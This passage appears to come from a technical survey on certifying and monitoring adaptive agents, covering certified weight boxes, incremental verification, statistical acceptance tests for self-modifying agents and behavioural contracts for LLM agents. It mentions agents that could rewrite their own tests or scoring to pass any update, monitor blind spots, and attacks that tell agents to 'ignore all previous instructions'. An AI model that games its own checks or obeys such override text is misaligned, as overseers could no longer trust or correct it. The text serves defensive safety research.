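- If the three safe actions together have a probability above 0.75, the likeliest of them has more than 0.25.
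- The unsafe action has less than 0.25.
- The top-ranked action is therefore safe.

A lower threshold wouldn't guarantee a safe choice. If the three safe actions split a total of 0.74 evenly, each has a probability of about 0.247, which is less than the unsafe action's 0.26. But a policy can fall short of the threshold and still choose safely. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1, they total only 0.65, but the first is still more likely than the unsafe action, at 0.35.

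Raising the total probability of the safe actions isn't always an improvement, either. In an example from Anisimov and colleagues, two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and the unsafe one has 0.40. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the most likely. The search therefore has to enforce the threshold, not just raise the total. For simplicity, it uses the largest M in any state, which makes it stricter than necessary in states with fewer safe actions.

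The final check compares the policy's raw scores. In each listed state, at least one safe action's lowest possible score must exceed the highest possible score of every unsafe action. The box is centred on the original weights, and the search maximises its volume by maximising the sum of the logarithms of its half-widths. When the agent later learns a new task with PPO, it clips its weights to the box after each step.

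### Results in grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues used Frozen Lake, a grid of ice and holes, to show that agents can forget safe behaviour when they adapt to a new layout. They compared agents that adapted freely, with elastic weight consolidation, or inside a certified box, then tested them on the original and new layouts.

| Layout | Adaptation | Dangerous states with a safe choice (old layout) | Episodes without a fall (old layout) | Goal reached (old layout) | Goal reached (new layout) |
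|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 4 × 4 | Free | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Diagonal 4 × 4 | Free | 53% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 67% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diagonal 6 × 6 | Free | 52% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 74% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
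| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Diagonal 8 × 8 | Free | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |

Each trained agent completed one test episode, so the standard grid's 10%, 60% and 100% mean one, six and ten agents out of ten. The samples are small, but SafeAdapt's safety rests on the proof, not the episodes. On the largest grid, 88% and 12% match seven agents and one agent out of eight, although the paper reports ten agents. If two runs are missing because no certificate was possible, the method is less dependable on large grids than it appears from the table.

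An agent can choose safely in most dangerous states and still be unlikely to complete a route safely. On the 8 × 8 grid, agents with elastic weight consolidation chose safely in 79% of the dangerous states. If a route passes through eight such states and the mistakes are independent, the agent completes it safely only 15% of the time.

The penalties fail because a strong enough pull from the new task can still move the weights. Suppose the penalty on a weight is 2,500 × importance × (change)², and the new task's loss has a constant slope of 1 with respect to that weight. A weight with an importance of 0.001 moves by 0.2, while one with an importance of 0.00001 moves by 20. The second weight may have looked unimportant only because the old task rarely relied on it, and a combination of such weights may decide what the agent does next to a hole.

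In a second game, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples on a 5 × 5 grid and has to avoid poisoned ones. Free adaptation and elastic weight consolidation each left unsafe choices in 7% of the old task's dangerous states, while SafeAdapt left none. But no agent picked up a poisoned apple in the old layout, because the unsafe choices were in states the agents didn't visit. Counting only accidents would not have revealed this difference, which might matter if an agent starts from another square.

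SafeAdapt preserved safety here but not skill on the old layout. Average reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91 with both SafeAdapt and free adaptation, and to 1.02 with elastic weight consolidation. On the new layout, SafeAdapt and free adaptation both scored 0.96, and elastic weight consolidation scored 0.86.

### From grids to drones

SafeAdapt requires a finite list of states. An engineer could divide a drone's speed into 30 steps and its distance from an obstacle into 300, which gives 9,000 combinations. But if the drone also tracks nine neighbours, each in one of 300 positions, the list has more than 10²⁶ entries. Real speeds and distances also fall between the steps, and a proof about the listed points doesn't cover those values.

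*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to cover the gaps. It studies networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. The method propagates a box of weights and a range of inputs through the network together, so one proof covers every input in the range. In tests that included aircraft collision avoidance, it produced useful guarantees within minutes for networks with millions of weights. An engineer could cover the drone's danger zone with such ranges, but the computed intervals widen with uncertainty in both the inputs and the weights, so the box of weights that can be certified is smaller.

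The labels also have to account for more than the next step. A drone flying at 15 m/s towards a wall 20 metres away needs 22.5 metres to stop, but it won't hit the wall in the next tenth of a second, so every action is still safe by SafeAdapt's definition. By the time some action counts as unsafe, there may be no safe action left, which would violate SafeAdapt's assumption that one always exists. The engineer can avoid this by using the braking formula from the collision contract. If they label every action except full braking as unsafe throughout the danger zone, M is 1, and full braking needs a probability above one half.

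Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, handle continuous states and unlimited time directly. They look for a set of states that contains every starting state and no forbidden one, and that the system never leaves, whichever weights from the box the controller uses. They train a second neural network to describe this set and check it with a constraint solver. They also propose moving the weights back into the box after each learning step. Anisimov and colleagues describe SafeAdapt as the first certificate on weights that protects an old task while an agent adapts to a new one. That claim is narrow, since Lechner and colleagues had already combined certified boxes with reinforcement learning. However, their method needs an exact model of how the system moves, while SafeAdapt needs only the labels.

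SafeAdapt also assumes that the agent always takes its top-ranked action. PPO normally samples actions according to their probabilities so the agent can discover better ones. With a threshold of 3/4, the unsafe action may keep a probability of almost 0.25. A drone that explores this way in ten dangerous states could have a 94% chance of taking at least one unsafe action. A drone that learns in flight therefore needs a shield while it explores, or must explore only in states where every action is safe.

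The certificate covers only the old task. On the new Frozen Lake layout, an agent may fall into any number of holes while it learns, because nobody has labelled them. The agent's input also states which layout it is on, and the proof assumes that this is correct. A drone's contract should avoid such task labels where it can and describe danger in terms that stay valid everywhere, such as speed and distance.

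Deep networks leave less room for learning. If a signal passes through ten weights in a row and the output may change by at most 10%, each weight may vary by only about 1%. Interval propagation exaggerates the effect of early layers most, because their uncertainty passes through all the later ones. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the search may therefore nearly freeze the early layers and leave most of the freedom to the last ones. A drone could then learn new reactions to what it already recognises, but it could hardly learn to recognise anything new. The box doesn't restrict normalisation statistics, so Wołczyk and colleagues avoided layers that use them and suggested freezing the statistics after the first task.

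The certificate doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy, as Anisimov and colleagues state explicitly. On the 8 × 8 grid, one agent in eight failed to reach the new goal. Before take-off, the engineer can train copies of the drone's policy on simulated wind, fog and heavy loads while keeping their weights inside the box, and search for a different box if they perform badly. In a situation that no simulation anticipated, the drone may need an update outside the box, and the certificate doesn't help determine whether that update is safe.

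## Checking each update before it is used

An update needs its own check if it leaves the certified box or if nobody could find a useful box. A drone can keep two copies of its network, one that controls flight and one that learns. From time to time it checks the learning copy's weights, then copies them into the flight network if they pass and discards them if they fail. A one-second check covers 50 Hebbian updates, because the drone never flies with the 49 intermediate versions.

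### Plans that an agent can re-check

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) describes how to check updates for agents whose plan is a finite automaton, a list of states with rules for moving between them. A program verifies that the plan has the required properties before deployment, and again whenever learning changes the plan. If a property no longer holds, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan.

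Gordon's example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The first rover collects samples and hands them to the second, which takes them to the lander. The lander transmits data to Earth. Some properties prohibit an event, such as the second rover delivering while the lander is transmitting. Others require one event to eventually follow another, such as the lander receiving something after the first rover delivers. To verify a property, the program searches every combination of states the three agents can reach.

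Some changes don't require checking the plan again. Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. The new plan allows only sequences of actions that the old plan allowed, all of which satisfied the properties, so deletion is safe even for "eventually" properties. But a plan that allows no sequences also satisfies every property, so the learner has to check separately that the plan is still useful.

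Gordon proved which properties survive each kind of change:

| Change to the plan | "Never" properties, one shared plan | "Eventually" properties, one shared plan | Agents that learn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved | Both preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or let the agent stay where it is | Preserved | May fail | Both may fail |
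| Add a transition or widen its condition | May fail | May fail | Both may fail |

The last column matters for a swarm. Suppose one rover changes state only on signal A and another only on signal B, so they never change state together. If the first rover also learns to react to B, the two can enter a combination of states that nobody has checked. When agents learn separately, only deleting and narrowing remain safe without a new check.

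For the other changes, Gordon's programs re-check only what the change can affect. The agents behave as before until they reach the changed transition, so the search can start there. In tests, three agents with 45 states each had 91,125 combinations of states. Rebuilding the joint plan and checking a "never" property took 0.40 seconds from scratch and about 0.0011 seconds incrementally. For an "eventually" property, the time fell from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds.

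The largest speed-up, about half a billion-fold, came from a test for widened conditions that examines only the changed transition. It took 6 microseconds, while a full check took 48 minutes. The full check listed every violation, more than 12,000 per run on average, whereas the quick test gives a single verdict. The quick test never passes an unsafe change, but it rejects many safe ones. False alarms made up a third of its verdicts for agents with 25 states and half for agents with 45. Gordon responds that an agent can try a long series of changes with the quick test in less time than one full check takes.

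### Why networks are different

Gordon's agents change one transition at a time, but a Hebbian update changes every plastic weight. A single weight can affect the response to almost every input. If the speed controller's weight goes from 0.2 to 0.3, its command changes at every speed except the target speed. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast between neural networks and ordinary software, where an edit often affects only a small part of a large program.

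Gordon's plans list the permitted actions and leave the choice between them open, so learning can delete an option. A controller network has no options to delete, because it computes one command for each input and an update replaces that command with another. The swarm's mask of unsafe actions is an exception. If learning may only add actions to the mask, it can't make any new sequence of actions possible, so Gordon's result for deletions applies as long as the mask leaves at least one action available.

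### Reusing the cases of an earlier proof

IVAN, the tool by Ugare and colleagues, stores the case splits of a branch-and-bound proof as a tree and starts the next proof from that tree.

In the paper's small example, the first proof needed nine rounds of computing bounds. Four were inconclusive, so the verifier split the problem further, and the other five settled the final cases. After the weights change, IVAN can skip the four inconclusive rounds and start with the five final cases. It also drops splits that hardly tightened the bounds the first time, which reduces the total to three rounds.

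Reusing the cases can't make the proof wrong, however much the weights have changed. A neuron is either active or inactive under any weights, so the old cases still cover every possibility, and IVAN computes new bounds for each of them. If a case no longer passes, the verifier splits it again, so a large update can make the proof slower.

IVAN was up to 43 times faster than starting from scratch, but its geometric mean speed-up was much lower, at 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Many of the tested updates quantised the network, rounding its weights to fewer digits. Ugare and colleagues proved that the old and new trees are identical if the weights change by less than a certain amount, and found that the trees often stay similar after larger changes.

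The conflicts that Elsaleh and colleagues store don't carry over in this way, because their method changes the query but never the network. When the weights change, a previously impossible combination of active and inactive neurons can become possible. Suppose two neurons both receive x, and an update changes the second neuron's input to x − 0.01. At x = 0.005, the first neuron is still active but the second no longer is. A verifier that still relied on the old conflict would skip this case and might miss a violation there.

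### Reusing the margin of an earlier proof

If a proof leaves a margin, small updates don't need new bounds. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) uses this as one of three ways to speed up repeated checks. In one example, a network's output must lie between −2 and 12. The verifier splits the inputs into two groups and finds that the outputs lie between 2 and 10 for one group and between 0 and 5 for the other. This leaves a margin of 2 on both sides, so the proof remains valid for any new weights that change no output by more than 2.

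The program measures each change from the weights it last verified, so small steps can't add up unnoticed. Once the weights have moved too far, it computes new bounds and a new margin. It keeps the old case splits as long as they work well and reuses the results for layers that haven't changed. If only the last layer changes, the ranges of all earlier neurons stay valid. Together, these methods made verification up to 100 times faster in tests that included changes to inputs as well as weights.

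Wei and Liu also verify less at a time, checking only the inputs that the network may receive now or in the near future and repeating the check as those inputs change. The drone's danger zone consists of 15 rectangles, each covering 1 m/s of speed. A drone at 10.5 m/s that can gain or lose 5 m/s every second stays between 9.5 and 11.5 m/s for the next 0.2 seconds, so it needs to check only three rectangles. But it has to finish the next check within those 0.2 seconds. If a check fails, Wei and Liu stop the process and repair the network, so a drone would have to switch to its fallback controller.

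None of this is fast enough to check every Hebbian update separately. If IVAN's average 3.8-fold speed-up also applied to the winner of the 2026 verification competition, most ACAS Xu checks would take up to 0.8 seconds instead of about three. This would fit within the one second that the swarm's adaptation budget allows, but not within the 20 milliseconds between updates. The competition also used a powerful graphics card, which a small drone doesn't carry.

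### Accepting an update on the strength of a test

Many clauses can't be written as a formula that a verifier could prove. For example, an engineer may want to know whether an agent finds missing people faster with new weights, or whether an agent built on a language model writes better code after rewriting its own instructions. The usual approach is to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and keep the better one.

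Errors accumulate when an agent tests many updates. Suppose 20 updates neither help nor harm, and a test mistakes such an update for an improvement 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of making this mistake at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The error rate rises further if the agent checks the results after each task and stops as soon as they look good, because an ordinary test is valid only when the number of tasks is fixed in advance.

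Anytime-valid tests allow the agent to stop testing at any point. One such test is a series of bets. The agent starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes half of what it has on each comparison. If the new version succeeds where the old one fails, the money grows by half. If the old version succeeds where the new one fails, it shrinks by half. A tie leaves it unchanged. If the new version is no better, the agent can't expect to make money, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore accept the update as soon as it has 20 units and still keep the error rate at 5%. It reaches 20 units after eight wins in a row, or after ten wins and one loss.

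This solves the problem of stopping early but not that of testing many updates. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem by dividing a fixed error budget among all tests. If the budget is 5%, the k-th test may have an error rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent.

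The drawback is that later updates need stronger evidence. At the tenth test, the agent has to reach 2,200 units instead of 20, which takes 19 wins in a row. The drone's 180,000th update, after an hour of flight, would take 68 wins in a row. The required number of wins grows slowly, but no drone can fly a test route in the 20 milliseconds between updates, so it would have to test many updates together.

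The guarantee also depends on how the agent runs the tests. It has to finalize the candidate before it draws new test tasks, and count every test it starts, including those it abandons. The candidate must not be able to alter the tasks, the scoring or the record of the budget, because an agent that could rewrite its own test could pass any update. Wu and colleagues therefore keep these outside the part of the system that may change itself.

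### What the error budget buys

Wu and colleagues tried their method on a program that calculates integrals and can adjust its own settings. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes in each run. When the program accepted any change that did better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. With the error budget, no run did. The tests needed about nine times as many comparisons, though. An ordinary 5% limit for each test also prevented every error, with slightly fewer comparisons.

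In a second set of simulations, the error budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all the mistakes it prevented involved accepting changes that made no difference. It also rejected more of the useful changes, so the final performance was lower. One reason is that useful updates are less likely to pass late in the series, when the allowed error rate is stricter. A new version that wins 55% of comparisons had a 29% chance of passing within 512 comparisons at an error rate of 5%, but only a 4.6% chance at the rate for the tenth test. Even the best possible test at that rate would pass this version less than 15% of the time.

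The researchers also trained an image classifier under the same rule. The first candidate correctly classified 3,941 images that the old version got wrong and misclassified 954 that the old version got right, so the program accepted it. The second candidate scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the old version on the development images. On the test images, however, it corrected 401 of the old version's errors and introduced 405 new ones, so the program kept the old version.

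Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) consider such budgets too strict. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, they instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. They tested this on agents that answered questions about texts and solved programming problems. When an agent accepted every change with a higher score, on average 46% of the accepted changes made it worse. The new test reduced this to 2.8%, and the agents ended up with higher scores than under stricter tests.

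This rule works well for a clause about average performance, where a later update can make up for a loss, but poorly for braking, where a single harmful update can cause a crash. If the permitted share is 10% and the agent accepts 50 updates, about five of them may be harmful. Strict error budgets have the same weakness as any clause about an average, since Wu and colleagues certify an improvement only in the average score.

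### Certificates for agents that modify themselves

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds anytime-valid tests into a programming agent called SEA. SEA's language model never changes, but SEA can change which of several short strategy instructions it tends to give the model. It can also edit the surrounding program, including the limit on the number of steps the agent may take.

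To test such an edit, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes a lower limit on the average gain that stays valid no matter how often it is checked. It then subtracts a correction from this limit, because an edited agent behaves differently and so produces different data. SEA accepts the edit if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss. It records each verdict in a certificate, along with how much of the error budget the test used. This budget has to cover an unlimited number of tests, which makes it easy to divide incorrectly. Sengupta points out that the shares given by one obvious formula add up to 1.69 times the total.

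The certificates are weaker than their name suggests. The size of the correction depends on how strongly the agent's changes affect its own data, which the engineer has to guess. Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved the guarantees for the combined system, although each statistical method is sound by itself.

On 52 real programming tasks, SEA with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 34, compared with 29 when its learning and search methods were off. With another model, GLM 5.2, the number rose from 24 to 28. But these runs skipped the test for program edits because it added about 90 minutes to each round. When Sengupta ran this test without the other methods, it accepted no edits, so the agent was the same as the one that had solved 29 tasks, yet it solved 36. Chance alone can evidently change the result by seven tasks, more than the gains of five and four. The experiments therefore show neither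 that SEA improves the agent nor that its certificates prevent bad edits.

### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators face the same problem when the maker of a medical device wants to retrain its software after approval. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The FDA finalised its guidance for devices with AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

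- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol that specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

For example, a plan might let the maker of a tumour detector retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed number of fresh test cases. The FDA approves this test once, and the maker applies it to each new version. Using the detector for a different disease would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

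The choice of reference matters here too, because small permitted losses can add up. If the original detector finds 95% of tumours and each new version may find up to 1 percentage point fewer than the last, the detector may find only 90% after five updates. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2021 study by Feng, Emerson and Simon examined this gradual decline, called "bio-creep", in medical software that learns. SEA's permitted loss creates the same risk, because SEA compares each edit with the version just before it. A plan can prevent this by also comparing every new version with the one the regulator originally approved.

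### Choosing a check

The engineer should choose the check for each clause of the contract separately, since one update may need a proof for braking and a test for flight time. An update is used only if it passes every check.

| Situation | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay inside a certified box, or the update only removes options | Preserve by construction: apply the update without a new check | A Hebbian update clipped to the box; a new entry in the mask of unsafe actions |
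| The clause has a formula, and a verifier can finish before the deadline | Re-prove: fly with the old weights until the proof is complete | Full braking everywhere in the danger zone |
| The clause has no formula, fresh test cases are available, and an occasional mistake is tolerable | Test: compare with both the current and the approved version, and charge the test to the error budget | Average flight time; a language-model agent's new instructions |
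| The proof fails or runs out of time, the test is inconclusive, or the update would change the check itself | Refuse: keep the old version | A braking network that the verifier can't settle in time; an agent's edit to its own scoring program |

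## Monitoring the contract in operation and responding to a violation

A drone can violate its contract even if its weights passed every check, because the checks rely on assumptions about the wind, the sensors and the brakes that may stop being true in flight. A runtime monitor tests the contract's clauses while the drone operates. It can test clauses that no verifier can check, but it observes only what happens.

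Suppose a drone flies for an hour at no more than 7 m/s, and the monitor finds that every command satisfied the braking clause. The same weights may still fail to brake at 12 m/s. Checking that the weights are still inside a certified box can rule out such a failure, because the proof also covers inputs the drone hasn't received yet.

| What the monitor reads | What it can check | What it misses |
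|---|---|---|
| The size of each update and the distance from the approved weights | Limits on weight change; membership of a certified box | Bad behaviour inside limits that nobody has proved safe |
| The proposed action and the current state | Full braking in the danger zone | Responses to situations that haven't occurred |
| Sensor timestamps and a second sensor | Preconditions on the sensor data | Errors that both sensors share |
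| Results over many routes | Average performance | Sudden changes, until enough results come in |

A monitor that checks an action before the motors carry it out works as a shield. A monitor that reads the drone's speed can detect a violation only after the drone exceeds the speed limit, but it can warn earlier if it tracks the robustness margin and raises an alarm when the margin gets small.

### Agents that adapt without changing their weights

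Agents built on language models usually keep the same weights while in use. They adapt through their context (the text the model reads before each step), notes stored in memory, and the tools they can call. For example, a customer might tell a support agent that refunds no longer need approval. If the agent saves this to memory, it may treat every later customer differently.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) lists other sources of change, including new model versions, revised policies and different access rights. Most of them come from outside the team that runs the agent. A contract for such an agent therefore has to limit what the agent does, since a limit on weight change would always hold.

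### Agent Behavioral Contracts

The most detailed proposal comes from Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*. Its contracts have four kinds of parts:

- Preconditions must hold before a session starts.
- Invariants restrict the agent's state at every step. An adviser on personal finance, for instance, must never reveal personal data and should keep a professional tone.
- Governance rules restrict its actions, for example by forbidding certain tools or limiting spending.
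- Recovery rules specify what to do when the agent breaks a soft constraint.

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract. An agent may violate a soft one as long as it recovers within a fixed number of steps, so a "soft invariant" isn't an invariant in Meyer's sense. If no recovery rule applies, the monitor reports a failure and leaves the problem to a person or another program.

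Language models choose their words partly at random, so Bhardwaj defines compliance in terms of probability. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if two statements each hold with probability at least p:

- the agent keeps every hard constraint at every step of the session;
- whenever the share of soft constraints it keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

In a contract with ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, breaking one constraint is within the tolerance. If the agent breaks two at step 4, it must be breaking at most one by step 7. This definition allows the agent to break the same constraint at every step of every session. It also allows the agent to break all ten for three steps, comply for one and start again, which puts it outside the tolerance 75% of the time. An engineer who wants to prevent these patterns needs a separate limit on the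 total number of violations.

Recovery matters most in long sessions. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of complying at each step, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If recovery fixes 95% of violations, only 0.05% of steps end in a lasting violation, and the agent avoids these for 100 steps 95% of the time. Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear formula is only a lower bound. The decay is still exponential, though much slower. Over 5,000 steps, the agent's chance of avoiding a lasting violation is 0.9995 to the power of 5,000, or 8%.

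Testing whether an agent reaches a given p takes many sessions. A standard bound requires 18,445 sessions to estimate p to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. Bhardwaj recommends a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and needs about 150 to 300 sessions to distinguish a reliability of 95% from one of 90%. An ordinary test of 95% against 90% with the same error rates needs about 290 sessions, and the sequential test's theoretical average is 159, so stopping early reduces the number of sessions by a little under half. The paper reports a 60- to 120-fold reduction, but that figure compares the sequential test with the 18,445 sessions needed to estimate p, which is a different task.

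### The drift bound

Bhardwaj also proposes a score for drift, the distance between an agent's current behaviour and its behaviour in a compliant reference session. The score runs from 0 to 1 and averages two parts. The first is the weighted share of constraints that the agent is breaking. The second compares how often it takes each action with how often it did in the reference session. The second can give an early warning, for example if a financial advice agent starts to use its trading tool more often but hasn't yet made a forbidden trade.

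The paper's main theorem models the drift D by the equation

change in D per unit of time = α − γD + random noise

Here α is the agent's natural tendency to drift, and γ is the strength of the correction. Drift and correction cancel out when D = α/γ, which is 0.1 for α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 per turn.

D approaches α/γ because the gap g between them changes at a rate of −γg plus noise. Without noise, the gap would shrink by about 18% per turn. Noise of strength σ adds σ² to the average of g² per unit of time, while correction removes 2γ times that average, so the average settles at σ²/(2γ). With σ = 0.02, D typically stays within about 0.03 of 0.1. By the theorem, the chance that D is above 0.2 at a given moment is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Over a long enough session, though, D will almost certainly exceed 0.2 at some point.

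The algebra is sound, but the equation assumes most of the conclusion, because its correction grows in proportion to the drift. In the experiments, the monitor sends a single request to rewrite the answer whenever the agent breaks a soft constraint. The theorem also requires α, γ and σ to stay constant, but they may change if the task does. The condition that the paper highlights, γ > α, guarantees only that average drift stays below 1, which is the highest possible score anyway.

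### What the experiments measured

In the main experiment, seven language models from six companies gave financial advice in six-turn conversations. Each model held 30 conversations with a contract and 30 without, on ten tasks such as retirement planning and debt consolidation. With a contract, the model's instructions included the rules, and the monitor gave it one chance to correct an answer that broke a soft rule. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each answer against 12 rules.

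| Average over seven models | With contract | Without contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules kept | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Soft rules kept | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Soft violations per conversation | 6.15 | 0.10 |

Agents with a contract apparently broke far more soft rules than agents without one. Bhardwaj attributes this to a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal violations that were always there. But Bhardwaj also ran the conversations without a contract through the same evaluator afterwards, which should have exposed hidden violations, and it found almost none. Either the contracts made the agents worse or the two counts aren't comparable. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 violations in six turns with a contract and none without, which suggests that something about the contract or its scoring produced roughly one violation per turn.

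The gains on hard rules were small. They were statistically significant for two models, Mistral Large 3 (from 83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (from 91.4% to 94.6%). The monitor logged hard violations but didn't try to correct them. With a contract, these models still averaged 4.23 and 1.93 hard violations per conversation, and one is enough to breach the contract. The (p, δ, k) definition depends on the share of conversations with no hard violations, but the tables give the average share of rules kept.

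A second experiment tested the drift bound in conversations of 12 turns. Average drift was 0.139 across four models and never rose above 0.264. According to the equation, drift should change fastest at the start and then level off, but GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the last turn. It was still rising when the experiment ended. Bhardwaj didn't measure drift in the conversations without a contract, so the results can't show that contracts reduced it.

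In a third experiment, users tried to make the agents break their rules, for instance by telling them to ignore all previous instructions. Contracted agents still kept at least 91% of their hard rules on average for every model and attack tested. The largest drop, 6.7 percentage points, came when Llama 3.3 70B received contradictory advice. The results table has no matching hard-rule figures for agents without a contract.

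The last experiment removed parts of the contract to find out which ones mattered. Without recovery, a combined reliability score fell by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for all four models, the shares of rules kept, the number of soft violations and the average drift were identical to the last digit reported. The drop must therefore come from the part of the score that rewards recovery. If recovery held drift down, removing it should have raised the drift. Identical averages are also surprising for models that answer partly at random. According to the paper, each version of the contract had its own conversations, but these each used only about a fifth as many tokens as those in the main experiment. The identical averages and the lower token counts would both fit a single set of conversations scored in five ways.

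Bhardwaj reports that checking the rules takes under 10 milliseconds per step. This figure assumes that another program has already worked out whether an answer contains personal data or has the right tone. In the experiments, doing so required an extra call to GPT-4o-mini on every turn. Microsoft's content filter also blocked 40 to 60% of legitimate conversations because the rules contained words such as "prohibited". Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and switch to a less strict filter.

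### Reliability of several agents together

If two agents work in sequence and each meets its contract 95% of the time, multiplying the rates gives the correct chance that both succeed, 90.25%, only if their failures are independent. The chance is 90% if the agents never fail on the same task and 95% if they always fail together.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the independence assumption, which the first paper had stated but not checked. In 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to another, and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents used the same model, mistral-small-24b, they failed together in 90% of the cases in which at least one failed. The table applies this figure to two agents with 95% reliability.

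| How failures are related | Both succeed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 90% | 0% |
| Independent | 90.25% | 0.25% |
| Together in 90% of cases with a failure | 94.7% | 4.7% |
| Always together | 95% | 5% |

If both agents have to succeed, shared failures make the pair succeed more often than multiplying their success rates predicts. If the second agent is a backup or a reviewer, the pair fails only when both fail, which happens 19 times more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts. A reviewer that uses the same model as the writer will miss many of the writer's mistakes.

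Using a different model for the second agent made shared failures significantly less common. Once the models differed, choosing one from another company had no significant further effect, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They warn that simple measures such as the 90% figure can rank two systems in the wrong order, because these measures depend on how often each agent fails.

Dropping the independence assumption altogether often leaves no useful guarantee. If four agents are each 75% reliable, their failures might never overlap, so at least one agent would fail every time. The guaranteed rate at which all four succeed is therefore 4 × 75% − 300% = 0%. Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures depend on each other can be worse, because if the model is wrong, more data narrows the interval around the wrong number without revealing the error.

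The sequel instead measures how often agents succeed together, then calculates the worst case consistent with those measurements. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 combinations. The probabilities of these combinations are unknown, but they must add up to 1 and agree with the measured rates, within margins that allow for the limited sample. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the lowest success rate that satisfies these conditions. In data from four agents in sequence, increasing the number of measured rates from ten to fourteen raised this guaranteed minimum from 24.6% to 41.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also provide an anytime-valid version for systems under continuous monitoring.

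Drones in a swarm may fail in the same way if they start with copies of the same network. An engineer who relies on one drone to cover an area that another has missed should measure how often both miss the same person.

### Contracts about the order of events

Many rules for agents concern sequences of actions. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, express these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". Their system, ContrAgent, monitors the agent's tool calls. Its basic conditions are tests that a program can decide, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, how often it did so, or whether an amount exceeds a limit.

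Each contract is an assume-guarantee pair. For an agent that issues refunds, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data. The guarantee might require approval before any refund, limit refunds to the authorised amount, and require a confirmation email after each one. ContrAgent gives one of three verdicts:

- Idle: the assumption has failed, and no later event can restore it.
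- Fail: the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair, while the assumption hasn't permanently failed.
- Active: neither has happened yet.

The table shows five separate cases, with an authorised amount of $200.

| Event | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up an order | Active | The call goes ahead |
| The agent tries to issue a refund without approval | Fail | ContrAgent blocks the call |
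| The agent refunds $150 after approval | Active | The refund goes ahead, and the email is still due |
| The session ends before the agent sends the email | Fail | ContrAgent can only record the violation |
| The policy service returns invalid data | Idle | ContrAgent blocks further action |

The last case avoids a problem with the learning speed controller's contract, which required nothing more of the controller once a forbidden gust had violated the assumption. ContrAgent also treats a failed assumption as a reason to stop. A monitor can block a forbidden action, but it can't make the agent carry out a required one, such as sending the missing email. Until the session ends, the agent could still send it.

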